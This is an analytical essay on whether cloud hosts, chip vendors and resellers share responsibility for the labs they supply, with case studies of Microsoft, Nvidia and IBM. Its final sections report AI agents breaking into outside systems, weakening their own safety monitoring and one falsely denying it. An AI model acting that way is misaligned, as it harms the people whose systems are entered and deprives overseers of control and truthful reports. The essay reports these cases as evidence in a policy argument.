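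| Anthropic's supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Known terms for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Anthropic can leave if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not remedy it, and can cancel some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Google | About $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google does not remedy |
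| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Amazon does not remedy |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

Except in SpaceX's case, these terms describe when Anthropic may leave, not when the supplier may suspend service. Amazon's standard cloud agreement lets it suspend a customer whose use of the service creates a security risk or could expose Amazon to liability. But a customer spending $110 billion can negotiate its own terms, and Anthropic may have persuaded Amazon to waive that right, as Israel reportedly did in Project Nimbus. Google and Amazon have also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so cutting it off would hurt their investments as well as their sales.

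Less is public about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed compute contracts at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits. It counts $730.4 billion for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, and lists Amazon as another large supplier. Most of this total has no disclosed cancellation terms. OpenAI was still adding suppliers in November 2026, when a smaller provider agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, using chips from Nvidia's rival AMD (Dina (2026), *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no outside host could cut off most of its work.

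Under its agreements, SpaceX comes closest to being a supplier that regularly decides whether to continue. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term, because it might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight". He also promised Anthropic a reasonable way out, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Under the terms at the time, either side could have given notice from about August 2026. The companies later enlarged the deal and moved the earliest notice date to January 2027, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out from their filings.

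If SpaceX gave notice in January, the first agreement would end by early April. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, Amended* that the long-term capacity meant to replace it might not have arrived by then. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion for short-term compute. SpaceX received about $5 billion from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If both figures describe the same purchases, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure. Its share of the capacity would have been smaller, because short-term compute costs significantly more per unit.

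A host may also stop providing compute because it runs out of money. Some of Anthropic's suppliers still need financing to buy chips and build sites, and the prospectus warns that they may deliver late or not at all. In November 2026, after raising $20 billion, Oracle felt the need to say that its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina (2026), *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

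### Can a vendor switch off a chip it has sold?

A host can switch off its own machines at any time, but Nvidia says it cannot do this to the chips it sells. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor is a hidden way into it. Nvidia published this in August 2025, when some American policymakers wanted built-in controls and Chinese regulators had just asked the company whether its H20 chips could report their location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* quotes Nvidia's argument that such controls would be a gift to hackers.

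Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since few Chinese companies would buy a chip they thought an American company could disable. But its security argument is serious. Its chips also run hospital scanners and air-traffic radar, and an attacker who learned to operate a switch built into every chip could turn those off too. The argument is weaker against a control fitted only to data-centre chips, with the buyer's knowledge.

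A vendor could also try to disable chips through a firmware update, but the customer would have to install it. A lab that suspected a trick could keep the old version or disconnect its machines from the internet. A vendor can therefore do little to a chip already in a customer's building unless a control was built in before the sale.

One proposal is to build chips with a licence that runs out. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described a version called offline licensing. The chip would count its work and, after a fixed amount of processing, stop or slow down until the owner entered a new code signed by the vendor or a regulator. The owner could carry the code to the machine by hand, so disconnecting it from the internet would not get around the control. If each code lasted a month, a refusal to issue the next one would take effect within a month, and selling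 a chip would become much more like renting it out.

Location checks are less drastic, and closer to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill, as drafted, would require checks on where the chips are, through inspections of facilities, statements by companies or signals from the chips. For example, a server in a known place could time a chip's reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip sold to a company in Texas was not in Shanghai, but it would not show what the chip was doing or switch it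 off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it. The conversation was unrecorded, so this claim rests on the word of one of the bill's sponsors, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it. Still, timing a signal is much simpler than building a secure licence into a chip.

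By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill. The Chip Security Act is very probably one of the three, because Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version and Senator Jim Banks names Cotton among those whose export-control measures are in the defence bill, in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026).

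### Two cut-offs, with invented numbers

Suppose a lab normally uses 100 units of compute a month, and one host provides 40 of them. The host closes the account, and the lab has no spare machines elsewhere and takes nine months to replace that capacity. It loses 40 units a month for nine months, or 360 units, which is 30 percent of its normal annual use.

Suppose instead that the lab owns the chips that provide those 40 units, and that their vendor stops issuing updates on the same day. The chips keep working, but updates would have made them a little faster. The lab therefore falls behind by 1 percent of their output in the second month, rising by a point each month to 8 percent in the ninth. These losses add up to 36 percent of 40 units, or 14.4 units. The lab loses 25 times as much when the host stops providing compute.

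Changing the assumptions narrows or widens the gap.

| What happens | Units lost in nine months |
|---|---|
| Host stops at once, and all the replacement capacity arrives after nine months | 360 |
| Host gives 90 days' notice, and the lab starts looking for a replacement that day | 240 |
| Host stops at once, and replacement capacity arrives in nine equal monthly steps | 200 |
| Vendor ends updates and repairs, and a further 2 percent of the chips fail each month | About 43 |
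| Vendor ends updates only | 14.4 |

A host that wants to stop contributing to something harmful without wrecking the lab's legitimate work could give 90 days' notice and reduce the lab's loss by a third. But if the harm is urgent, the host would contribute to it for another 90 days.

The vendor's cut-off gets worse with time, because the lab falls further behind every month. At the same rate of growth, the loss would take about three and a half years to reach 360 units, and by then the lab would probably have replaced the chips anyway. But it would need somebody to sell it new ones. Suppose the lab had planned to add 10 units of capacity every month, starting in the second month, with chips from the same vendor. If the vendor refuses to sell and nobody else can, the lab misses 10 units in the second month, 20 in the third, and so on up to 80 in the ninth. The total is 360 units, as much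 as the lab lost when the host closed its account.

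## What did Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM do when their support was questioned?

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud services it provided to the Israeli military because of how one unit had used them. Nvidia has faced questions about the help its engineers gave the Chinese company DeepSeek, and IBM spent years defending its business with South Africa's apartheid government. All three suppliers kept working with their customers after the first contract, though only DeepSeek is an AI lab.

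### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic surveillance unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to +972's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the arrangement followed a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, helped build a separate section of Azure for the unit. An internal document described their contact with the unit as daily.

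The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects, but Azure let it keep the calls of millions. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may have belonged to other units. The Guardian's follow-up story, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, puts the call recordings alone at up to 8,000 terabytes.

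Three Israeli intelligence sources told the reporters that the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft's engineers also kept helping during the war. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, which Amnesty International and other groups also signed, cites a reported estimate of 19,000 hours of engineering support to Israeli intelligence units. That is about a year's work for ten engineers, which makes Microsoft look more like the company with technicians at Taif than like a provider that had only left an account open.

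Accounts differ on how much Microsoft knew. The company told the reporters that it had been helping Unit 8200 with cybersecurity and had not known about the surveillance of civilians. But an intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary had heard the unit was running out of space for audio files, adding that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". According to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties*, Microsoft's inquiry examined whether the Israeli staff had told head office everything they knew. The subsidiary's general manager announced his departure in May 2026. If the Israeli staff did withhold information, executives at head office may have sincerely denied knowing about the surveillance. On Lepora and Goodin's account, they would still have to answer for what they could and should have found out.

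Microsoft had already conducted one review. In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of staff, read internal documents and found no evidence that its technology had harmed anyone in Gaza. It warned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds, such as those of Project Nimbus. Neither limit explains why the review missed the phone calls, which were on Microsoft's own servers.

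Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records, but not the ministry's content, because Microsoft promises customers not to look at theirs. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on 25 September that the records supported parts of the Guardian's story and included evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He also thanked the newspaper, because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

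The privacy promise is reasonable, since a hospital would not want its cloud provider's lawyers reading patients' records whenever somebody made an accusation. But it leaves the provider depending on journalists and whistleblowers to find out about abuse. Microsoft acted without confirming the files' contents itself, so a supplier evidently does not need to inspect a customer's data before deciding to stop.

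By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. Sources told the Guardian that it did so in early August and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator about Microsoft's part in the move. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports the council's allegations that the transfer began the day after the Guardian's first story, and that Microsoft made it possible by raising the limits on how much data the customer could move at once. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the transfer had not impeded its investigation.

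Both accounts of the transfer could be true. A customer is normally entitled to move its data elsewhere, and a provider that refused would be keeping someone else's property. But if Microsoft raised the limits after reading that the data came from mass surveillance, it helped the surveillance continue on another company's machines. Much depends on whether staff specifically approved the increase or a routine process granted it. The regulator said in December 2025 that it was assessing the complaint.

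The cut-off was narrow. Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and gave the defence ministry a chance to show that it had used them within the rules. It continued to supply the ministry with software, engineering services, cloud computing and AI, including language translation, and to help protect Israel against cyberattacks. Microsoft has not published a list of what it disabled. A narrow cut-off can be a good thing, since there is little reason to stop an army's payroll system because of what an intelligence unit is doing. But a 2025 Associated Press investigation, also cited in Access Now's letter, found that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's AI tools to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, so translation for the ministry is not obviously harmless.

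The cut-off seems to have harmed the military little. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that, according to Israeli officials, Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and backed up the data, and the army's capabilities were not damaged. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but one source told +972 that the unit would have spent considerably less by buying its own servers, which also suggests that it could manage without Microsoft.

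Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, thinks companies like Microsoft may sometimes be the only effective check on a surveillance programme, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. He also worries that if Microsoft objects to the surveillance itself, and not just to hosting it, it might have to object to the unit's use of Word and Windows as well.

### Microsoft's promise to keep reviewing

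The inquiry ended on 4 June 2026, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Its findings had not changed since September. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and more guidance on when to raise concerns, which staff can already do anonymously.

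Microsoft also promised periodic reviews of its policies and how it applies them "in light of new information, such as evolving scope of work or intervening events". This is close to what renewable responsibility would require, and it goes further than the Arms Trade Treaty, which only encourages governments to reassess licences they have already granted. But Microsoft gave no dates for these reviews and named no event that would require one. It said only that it would reconsider what triggers extra checks.

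The promise also changed the position the board had taken in December 2025, when it asked shareholders to reject a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft's human rights checks worked. According to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025), the board said that the checks already followed the UN Guiding Principles and had been evaluated by outside experts. The proposal failed, but more than 26 percent of the votes supported it.

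Critics have asked Microsoft for two different things, which require different evidence. Some mainly want to know what happened. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) objects that the June summary leaves out whether the military used the recordings to choose targets and mentions no remedy for the people harmed. It also criticises Microsoft for firing four employees who had protested, since this may discourage others from reporting what they know. Investors holding more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares put the proposal forward again for the annual meeting on 8 December 2026. There seems to be no good objection to most of what they ask for, because Microsoft could publish much more about its own decisions without revealing a customer's files.

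Others want Microsoft to stop more of its work. Human Rights Watch's *Palestine* (2025) called the September cut-off an "important first step" and asked for a review of all the company's business with the Israeli authorities. On 7 December 2026, the evening before the annual meeting, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft its second warning in a year. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) sets out the coalition's demand that Microsoft end any service "potentially contributing" to violations against Palestinians. Taken literally, the demand could cover nearly everything a defence ministry does on a computer. The groups have a stronger case against the services closest to surveillance and targeting, and Microsoft could answer it by disclosing which of these it still provides.

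### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Nvidia's support for DeepSeek became public through records that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) obtained from Nvidia. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, described them in a letter to the US commerce secretary on 28 January. He wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek train its models much more efficiently, and that Nvidia had proposed packaging a DeepSeek model as a ready-made product for its own business customers. The records cover 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

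The letter quotes only a few phrases from the records. One credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to another, training DeepSeek's V3 model took only 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 58 days on 2,000 chips. Both phrases also appear, almost word for word, in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, so Nvidia's staff may have been repeating DeepSeek's description of its own work. The claim that Nvidia's engineers made a large difference rests more on Moolenaar's account of the records than on the words he quotes.

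Moolenaar was generous about what Nvidia knew, writing that DeepSeek had looked at the time like the civilian lab it said it was. It was on no American blacklist, nothing public linked it to the army, and Nvidia gave it the standard support for a legitimate customer. Later, in October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, cited Chinese procurement records as evidence that the military was adopting DeepSeek's models. Users reportedly included military hospitals and offices that plan for wartime mobilisation.

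Some of Moolenaar's conclusions go beyond the records. He inferred that Nvidia's help had enabled DeepSeek to come close to the best American models, which would undermine the purpose of US export controls. That is possible, but DeepSeek had capable engineers, and he quotes nothing that shows how well they would have done without Nvidia. He also concluded that selling chips to apparently civilian Chinese customers will "inevitably" lead to forbidden military use, because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence. One lab's history cannot show that this is true of every customer. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, so a military hospital could use one without DeepSeek's cooperation or knowledge.

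Nvidia could have declined to send its engineers in 2024, but by Moolenaar's own account it had no particular reason to refuse. Once it had a reason, it could refuse further help but could not take back what DeepSeek had already learned or published. For renewable responsibility, it therefore matters most whether Nvidia kept helping DeepSeek after the reports of military use appeared, which cannot be determined from 2024 records.

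Nvidia replied that China had "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. This resembles the replacement argument, but it does not address the engineering help. Moolenaar's complaint was that Nvidia had helped to improve a model the Chinese military now uses, and the military can run that model on Chinese chips.

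Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for stricter guidance and a briefing by 13 February. Earlier in January, the Trump administration had approved sales to China of a more powerful chip, the H200, on condition that the buyers did not assist the Chinese military. He argued that if Nvidia could not tell what DeepSeek would become, exporters could not be relied on to certify that buyers would meet this condition. That is a fair point about certificates signed at the time of sale. Continuing support could be useful here, because it gives the supplier later opportunities to ask questions and stop helping.

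### IBM in apartheid South Africa

IBM began operating in South Africa in 1952. The apartheid government classified people by race and used the categories to decide where they could live and whom they could marry. IBM's computers ran the register of everyone the government classed as white, Asian or "Coloured", its term for people of mixed ancestry. A British rival won the contract for a separate system to track the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry. Computer makers in those decades often rented out their large machines and sent their own engineers to maintain them, so IBM's business was more like a modern cloud provider's than a one-off seller's.

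South Africans who had suffered under apartheid later made more serious allegations in an American court. In *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants*, their lawyers, Hoffman, Hausfeld and colleagues, argued that IBM had provided customised technology that the government could not have built for itself, and had misled American officials about how the government used it. They also alleged that IBM had trained officials to produce identity documents, which they said the government used to take away Black South Africans' nationality. The claims never went to trial.

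IBM almost certainly knew what a racial register was for, because racial classification was the law in South Africa. The American government also showed its disapproval of such business in 1978, when it banned exports to the South African police and military. In 1985 President Ronald Reagan went further and barred exports of computers, and of goods and technology for servicing them, to agencies that enforced apartheid.

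Starting in the 1970s, American churches that owned IBM shares asked the company to stop supplying the South African government. IBM replied that it would not knowingly do business that helped to restrict human rights. Its chairman, Frank Cary, said the company had investigated reports that its products were used for repression and found no such use. IBM also argued that it did some good by staying in South Africa. In 1977 it was among the first companies to sign the Sullivan Principles, an American code that required equal pay and unsegregated workplaces there.

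Those commitments helped IBM's employees but not the people on the register. Cary's claim is also hard to accept unless one thinks that recording people's race for an apartheid government was not itself repressive. IBM had a better argument about its other customers, such as banks and hospitals, which would have struggled if the company had suddenly stopped repairing their machines.

In October 1986, with protests growing in the United States and unrest in South Africa, IBM announced that it would sell its subsidiary there to a new company set up for the benefit of the subsidiary's employees. The new company would keep selling and servicing IBM's products. Campaigners objected that IBM had left in name only, and they turned their attention to the parts, machines and technical help it still supplied. They had a point, because the engineers who visited customers still relied on IBM for what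 they installed, even though they no longer worked for it.

The lawsuit failed in 2015. Cabranes (2015), in *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co*, wrote for a federal appeals court in New York that the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged relevant conduct by IBM within the United States, as the Alien Tort Statute required. They would also have needed to show that IBM acted with the purpose of facilitating the crimes, not just with knowledge of them. The court also held that an unsuccessful bid for a contract does not violate international law, according to Justia's summary, *Balintulo v. Ford Motor Co* (2015). EFF (2015), a digital rights group supporting the plaintiffs, had argued that the steps an American parent company takes so that its foreign subsidiary can "service an abusive foreign client" should count in such a case.

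The court did not find that IBM's support was harmless or that the company didn't know what it was for. Eight years later, in the Cisco case, a different appeals court held that knowledge was enough. But the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling has since closed this legal route for both kinds of claim.

### What the suppliers knew, and what leaving changed

These cases only weakly support the claim that a continuing supplier learns more than a seller does. Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with Unit 8200, yet the company says it learned about the recordings from a newspaper. Nvidia's engineers may have understood DeepSeek's training methods very well without knowing who would use its models a year later. A supplier that works closely on a customer's system learns how it runs, but may learn what the customer does with it only by asking or from outsiders. IBM needed no inside knowledge, since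 anyone who read South Africa's laws could see what the register was for.

The suppliers also differed in what they could stop. Microsoft could disable a subscription at once. IBM could withhold new machines, parts and repairs, which would have degraded the system more slowly. Nvidia could only stop giving advice. None of them is known to have ended the activity its critics objected to. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings to another provider, and the South African government continued to have its IBM machines serviced. DeepSeek had already published the models that Nvidia was accused of improving.

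Timing explains part of this. Seven weeks passed between the Guardian's first story and Microsoft's announcement, and the data was apparently gone within days of the story. IBM gave its customers months of notice and a replacement, which spared the hospitals and banks but also the government. Microsoft could perhaps have frozen the suspect accounts during its review without deleting anything. Unit 8200 would have had to manage without the recordings or rely on copies, at least until the review ended. But a freeze would also have hurt the customer if the accusation had proved false.

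These three cases don't show that stopping support never works. All three became known because somebody accused the supplier, so they don't show how often suppliers notice a problem early and quietly refuse the work. They also don't show what would have happened if IBM had ended all its supplies in 1978, or if Amazon had refused to take Unit 8200's data. And storage for recordings is much easier to replace than a large training cluster.

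## Do suppliers of frontier AI labs bear a stronger, renewable responsibility?

A compute supplier can be complicit only if the lab it supplies is doing something wrong. When an air force bombs a town, the wrong is plain, and the dispute is about whether the company that services the jets is complicit. With a frontier AI lab, the main worry is a catastrophe that has not happened, such as a model that escapes its developers' control or helps somebody make a biological weapon. If no catastrophe ever comes, it is not obvious that the lab will have wronged anybody, or that its suppliers will have been complicit.

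### Risk without harm

If a firework maker stored gunpowder in the cellar of a block of flats for ten years without telling the tenants, and it never exploded, most people would say he wronged them anyway. Philosophers disagree about why. John Oberdiek argues that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options, such as sleeping in a building free of explosives. Sven Ove Hansson presumes that we should not expose other people to danger unless it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Stephen Perry denies that a risk is itself a harm, since the tenants are no worse off if nothing explodes, but even someone who agrees with him can call the firework maker reckless.

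Driving passes Hansson's test because, although it kills people, nearly everybody benefits from the roads, and drivers need licences, insurance and working brakes. A lab's defenders can argue similarly that its work is legal, governments encourage it, a great many people use its models, and nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. They can add that if lawful, useful work wronged everyone an accident might harm, it would be wrong to build a dam.

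The comparison with driving also exposes a weakness in this defence, because AI labs work under far fewer rules than drivers do. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will make large developers commission independent audits and publish summaries, but only from 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It is also doubtful that the public has accepted the bargain. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of American respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow development. Americans had nonetheless elected a government that wanted to press ahead, but most of the people whom a global catastrophe would reach do not live in the United States and had no say.

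The labs themselves acknowledge the danger. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is good evidence that Anthropic had considered such risks, and any supplier could have read it. We can infer little from it about how likely a catastrophe is, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

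Whether the risk is acceptable depends on its size and on what people get in return. Suppose a lab's work has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. Nobody would die in most years, but the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Many people would accept that risk if the same work produced medicines that saved 50,000 lives a year, but few would accept it for better advertising. Nobody knows the real figures, and informed estimates differ widely, so we can't use this kind of calculation to show whether the enterprise as a whole is acceptable.

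Particular things that labs do are easier to fault. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. These break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they had victims. If a lab sets agents loose with controls that its own staff have called inadequate, it wrongs the people whose systems they enter, and plausibly the people it endangers too. Someone who thinks advanced AI is worth building can accept all of this.

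A supplier might also be to blame for its own carelessness, even if the lab is blameless. Someone who hands a chainsaw to a toddler acts badly, although the toddler does nothing wrong. This could matter if a lab sincerely and reasonably believed its work was safe while its compute host had evidence that it was not. In practice the lab nearly always knows more than the host, so complicity is the more realistic charge.

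If imposing excessive risk is itself a wrong, the case for renewable responsibility is simpler in one respect, because a host can be responsible even if no disaster occurs. In the invented example, a lab exposes people to a new 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, or about 1 in 200 over five years. A host that renews in the fifth year helps to impose that year's risk, even if the first four years passed without a disaster.

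### Four suppliers compared

The case against the arms servicer rested on its new contributions, growing knowledge, power to stop and closeness to the wrong. For suppliers of a lab that takes excessive risks, these factors give the same answer about who is most and least responsible, but different rankings of those in between.

| Supplier | Fresh contribution | What it learns | Power to stop | Closeness to the risky work | Rank |
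|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of a dedicated cluster | Continuous, and large enough for a major training run | Size and timing of the lab's jobs | Great, since the lab may need a year or more to replace it | Its machines train and run the models | 1 |
| Chip vendor giving engineering help | Occasional, but each improvement lasts | How the training program works | Can refuse more help, but cannot take back advice | Its engineers work on the program itself | 2 |
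| Hourly cloud provider | Continuous, but standard and often small | Usage and billing | Immediate, though the lab can often go elsewhere | Its machines run whatever the lab sends | 3 |
| Reseller with no further tie | One delivery | Only what it reads in the news | None over chips it has delivered | Many later decisions lie in between | 4 |

The host of a dedicated cluster ranks first in the table because it scores high on nearly every criterion. It chose the lab as a customer, built or equipped a site for it, and provides something the lab could not quickly find elsewhere. This ranking assumes the host controls the machines. If the lab leases its own chips and the company only manages the building, the company may belong near the bottom.

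The chip vendor ranks above the hourly provider here because its help is made for one customer. Frontier training runs also need thousands of linked machines that labs reserve well in advance, so hourly rental is more likely to serve small experiments. But the order could easily be reversed. The vendor's engineers see more of the lab's work, but they mostly learn how fast a program runs, which is little help in judging whether the finished model will be safe. The hourly provider knows less but has a more useful power, because it can stop its contribution at once. And if an AI agent broke into a hospital's records from a machine rented by the hour, the machine's provider would be much closer to the break-in than the vendor's engineers would be.

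The hourly provider's contract in effect renews every hour without anyone deciding anything, so it would make no sense to count each hour as a new act of complicity. The provider's responsibility plausibly renews when it learns something serious about the lab, or when the lab asks for far more capacity, because someone at the company then has a real decision to make.

The reseller ranks last in the table for the same reasons as the dealer who sells a jet in peacetime. It would rank higher if it knew more at the time of the sale. A reseller that rushes ten thousand chips to a lab whose host has just cut it off over safety knowingly undoes the host's decision, and might bear more responsibility than anyone else in the table.

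Some companies fill several of these roles at once. Google designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and helps keep them running, so its contributions add up, like those of an arms company that both sells a jet and services it.

### What a supplier learns between renewals

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) estimated a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) to "low", though it added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A host that signed a contract in autumn 2025 and considered extending it a year later would therefore have seen the lab's own estimate of the danger rise.

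Outside reviewers can see more than suppliers. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, received both the full and the redacted drafts of Anthropic's first report (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). On 20 October 2026 it published a review of the newer estimate. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

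METR's reasoning matters especially to compute suppliers because compute is one of the main things that make models more capable. If limited capabilities are the chief reason for thinking the risk is low, each large new cluster helps weaken that reason. A host could read the review in October, be reassured that the risk is low, and then supply the machines for a model to which that finding no longer applied.

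*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

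The report's "many" could mean forty people or four thousand, and employees who talk to journalists may be more worried than those who don't. But other evidence makes the report easier to believe. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) says that by July more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs had signed a petition asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to advance beyond human control. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A supplier can't work out the probability of disaster from this evidence, but people who work with the models every day have told it that something may be wrong.

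By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

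OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these cases, and a supplier that punished it for honesty would encourage every lab to keep quiet. The delay is more troubling, because a host that renewed in July would not have known about most of the incidents, even if the agents had been running on its own machines.

Nearly all of this evidence came from the labs, a reviewer and journalists rather than from the suppliers' own contact with the labs, so a reseller could read most of it as easily as a host. Technicians on an air base might be the first to learn what the jets were doing. Compute suppliers seem to have less of that advantage, so a host differs from a reseller mostly in what it can still do in response to the same news.

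### What Google and Nvidia promised the White House

Better information may come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI), which President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The six include Google and Nvidia, two of the largest compute suppliers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. These companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. They should also make sure their models do not hack other systems.

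These duties, as Mascellino reports them, concern a company's own models. Google signed as the developer of Gemini. Nvidia is also a developer. According to Tom's Hardware, it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large model that anyone can download, in June 2026. The reported terms include no duty for Google to check what Anthropic does with Google's chips, or for Nvidia to check the labs that buy from it. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft and Amazon, two of the biggest hosts, did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord. Signing would have made little difference to their work as hosts.

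The companies have since accepted some deadlines (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form a safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The pledges remain voluntary, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

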